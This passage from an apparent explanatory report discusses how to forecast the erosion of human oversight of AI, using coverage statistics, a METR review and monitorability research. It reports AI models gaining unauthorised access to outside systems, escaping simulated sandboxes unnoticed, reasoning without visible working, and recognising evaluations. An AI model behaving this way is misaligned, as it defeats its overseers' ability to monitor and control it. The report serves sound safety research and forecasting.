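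These calculations leave out a sudden takeover. Suppose the forecaster assigns a 20% chance to gradual erosion, a 5% chance to a coming sudden takeover and a 75% chance to neither. If a coming takeover has no effect on either measure, any given result is as likely with a takeover coming as it is under "neither". After coverage falls and detection holds steady, the probability of gradual erosion drops to 7% but the probability of a takeover rises slightly, to 6%, so good test results can reassure people only about gradual erosion.

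### How missing data widens a forecast

Suppose a statistical office has records for 40% of AI-driven output and finds that humans verified 70% of that output. The verified output in the records is then 0.4 × 70%, or 28%, of all AI-driven output. The other 60% could be entirely unverified or entirely verified, so the true verified share lies between 28% and 88%.

A year later, the office again has records for 40% of output, and the verified share within them has fallen ten points to 60%. The true share for all output now lies between 24% and 84%. This range overlaps so much with the previous year's that the true share could have risen. A ten-point fall in the records would prove a fall in the true share only if the records covered more than about 91% of output in both years.

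Assumptions can narrow the range. Companies that keep good records probably check their work more carefully than companies that don't. If the office assumes that unrecorded output is checked no better than recorded output, the first year's range shrinks to between 28% and 70%. A forecaster can use this range but should state the assumption behind it.

A random sample of unrecorded output would narrow the range much further. Suppose inspectors trace 300 sampled pieces and conclude that people properly verified 90 of them, or 30%. The estimate for all output is then 28% + 0.6 × 30%, or 46%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 49%. Tracing 300 pieces of work through firms that keep no records would be slow, but it would reduce the uncertainty far more than collecting better data from firms that already have logs.

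Both calculations assume that the office knows how much output is missing. An organisation can get this wrong even about its own systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, and that these contained a fourth incident.

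Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no other cases as serious. At one minute per transcript, a person working 1,500 hours a year would need about 100 years to read 9.2 million, so having humans review them all was not realistic. This second search covered much more than the first, but it relied on an AI system to recognise misbehaviour by closely related AI systems.

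Researchers can also disagree about data they have seen. METR, which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Publishing that evidence would let more people examine the question, but forecasts might still differ widely.

### Misleading trends

A change in a product's default settings can look like a change in how carefully people work. For example, Claude Code's new default in August 2026 moved many sessions from human approval to an automated check. Suppose people approved commands in 75% of sessions in July and in 35% in September. That drop would be a single step, and the figure might not move again until the default next changed, even though a straight line through the two figures would reach zero in November.

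A forecaster should therefore treat the periods before and after the change in default as separate series. Companies could help by publishing the dates of these changes and reporting separately on users who had chosen a setting for themselves. If those users also moved away from approving commands, their habits would be changing. A new default can also raise the figure. If a company made approval compulsory again, coverage would jump, but users might pay no more attention than before.

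Delays are harder to correct. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators, which change only after the thing they measure, among the ways sensing can fail. Detection rates calculated from company records have this weakness because missed errors take time to surface. Suppose reviewers catch 50 of the 100 serious errors in a year's work. Of the 50 they miss, 10 come to light within three months and a total of 40 within two years. The reviewers would appear to have caught 50 of 60 errors (83%) after three months, but 50 of 90 (56%) after two years.

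The following year, reviewers catch only 40 of 100 errors. Three months later, 12 of the 60 missed errors have been found, so the apparent detection rate is 40 out of 52, or 77%. A forecaster who compares this with the older work's 56% will conclude that review is improving, when it has got worse. The comparison is fair only if both rates are measured the same length of time after the work was done. At three months, the rate was 83% for the older work and 77% for the newer work.

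A detection rate measured when a company introduces an AI system will go out of date. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI system that can only give advice gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and that the system's answers affect how fast this happens. A test at launch can't measure how much trust will build up later, so testers need to repeat it after months of use.

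A published target gives companies a reason to rush approvals. The feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe could raise coverage even if nobody tries to, because training makes AI output easier to approve. Planted-error tests are harder to game, though reviewers may learn what planted errors look like. Forecasters have reason to be suspicious if a targeted figure improves while related measures that nobody rewards, such as customer complaints or emergency repairs, stay the same or get worse.

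### METR's reasons for thinking the risk was low

Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that the models pursue goals people didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, October 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

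METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

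For a forecaster, the reason the risk is low matters more than the finding that it is low. If safeguards kept it low, it might stay low as models improved, but if the models' limited ability did, a good safety record is weak evidence about the next model. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that an AI system attempts something catastrophic, a 1% chance that it could succeed if nobody intervened, and a 50% chance that a check stops it. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If the chance that it could succeed rises to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2.5%.

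Raising the detection rate from 50% to 90% would cut the risk by 0.04 percentage points in the first case and by two percentage points in the second. A low verified share may therefore do little damage today and a great deal later, and a forecaster can't tell from the share alone how much damage to expect.

Testers are also finding it harder to establish what models can't do. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend and probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, though it based this partly on additional information from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that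 abilities might change suddenly with scale. A forecast that assumes models have limited abilities therefore needs an expiry date, such as the release of the next major model.

### AI systems that are harder to monitor

The case for letting human review decline depends on automated checks that work. The relevant property is "monitorability", which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. One common monitoring method is to have a second AI model read the first model's actions and the reasoning it writes while it works.

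*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change, and warned that its foundations would erode unless people acted. In a personal comment, Taylor rated oversight at the time as "Not great, not terrible", because people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did something bad. The institute then tested new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

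A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best for any model was about six minutes. Monitoring a model's written reasoning reveals less if the model can do more without writing. The summary also reports that recent models were better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

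In another experiment, models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what an AI system can reach. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

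The 45% leaves out the 64% of trials in which the model refused to try. Counting those, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in about 16% of trials. The 45% is the better guide to what might happen if a model had decided to escape, because the 16% also depends on how often the model agrees to try. Neither figure estimates how often models escape in real use, on which the report has no data. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

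Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one set of tests, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Good behaviour in these tests is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Similarly, a reviewer who recognises planted errors may be less careful in ordinary work.

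These results should make a forecaster less willing to assume that good automated checks explain a fall in human review. But weaker monitoring doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times in a million tasks and monitors catch 85 of these cases. If a newer model misbehaves 20 times in a million tasks and monitors catch only half, the number of missed cases falls from 15 to 10. The forecaster needs to know both how often models misbehave and what share of cases monitors catch, and the rate of misbehaviour is difficult to estimate without effective monitoring.

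### Two questions for forecasters

AI companies' published thresholds mostly concern what AI can do. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* updates its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing biological and chemical weapons. Kulveit and colleagues suggest useful things to measure, but a forecasting question also needs a number, a date and a source to settle it. Two public records of human involvement are now detailed enough to provide all three.

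The first is GitHub, where Bodkin and colleagues measured human review in 2,135 AI-related software projects.

> In June 2027, will people have reviewed fewer than 60% of the changes merged in these projects? A change counts as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks. Reviews by AI systems do not count.

The answer would be available in September 2027. In June 2026, coverage was 68.4% overall, 77.1% without the high-volume accounts and 19.8% for those accounts alone. If the last two rates stay the same, overall coverage will drop below 60% once the high-volume accounts contribute about 30% of changes. Their share grew from 4.7% to 15.2% in 27 months. If it keeps growing at the same compound rate, it will reach about 26% by June 2027, and overall coverage will be about 62%. If coverage for those accounts also halves, overall coverage will be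 almost exactly 60%. It is therefore uncertain whether overall coverage will be below 60% in June 2027.

Whoever runs the question should publish the list of projects beforehand, recalculate the figure for June 2026 with the same software, and state what happens if a project closes. The question covers all changes, so the answer doesn't depend on detecting AI use. A "yes" would be weak evidence of lost control, especially if the high-volume accounts caused the whole fall. Forecasters would learn more if the rate for everyone else fell below 70%, because this would mean ordinary contributors had changed their habits.

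The second source is the European Commission's database of content moderation decisions.

> Across the eight social media platforms in the study by Trujillo and colleagues, will the share of decisions marked "fully automated" rise by a median of at least five percentage points from the first half of 2026 to the first half of 2027?

The platforms have already submitted the decisions for the earlier period, so anyone can calculate the starting figures before making a forecast. Using the median limits the effect of a change in one company's reporting. If one platform that had marked no decisions as fully automated began to mark 90% that way, that alone would raise the average across the eight by 11 points but would hardly move the median. The result would show only whether platforms report less human involvement in their decisions to restrict content.

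A question about detection rates would be more informative than either of these, but settling it would require a new test. Forecasters could make the question conditional: if an independent group repeats Anthropic's test of dangerous commands with at least 1,000 programmers by the end of 2027, will the programmers reject fewer than 10% of the commands? Participants in Anthropic's test rejected 13.6%. If nobody repeats the test by the deadline, the question is void.
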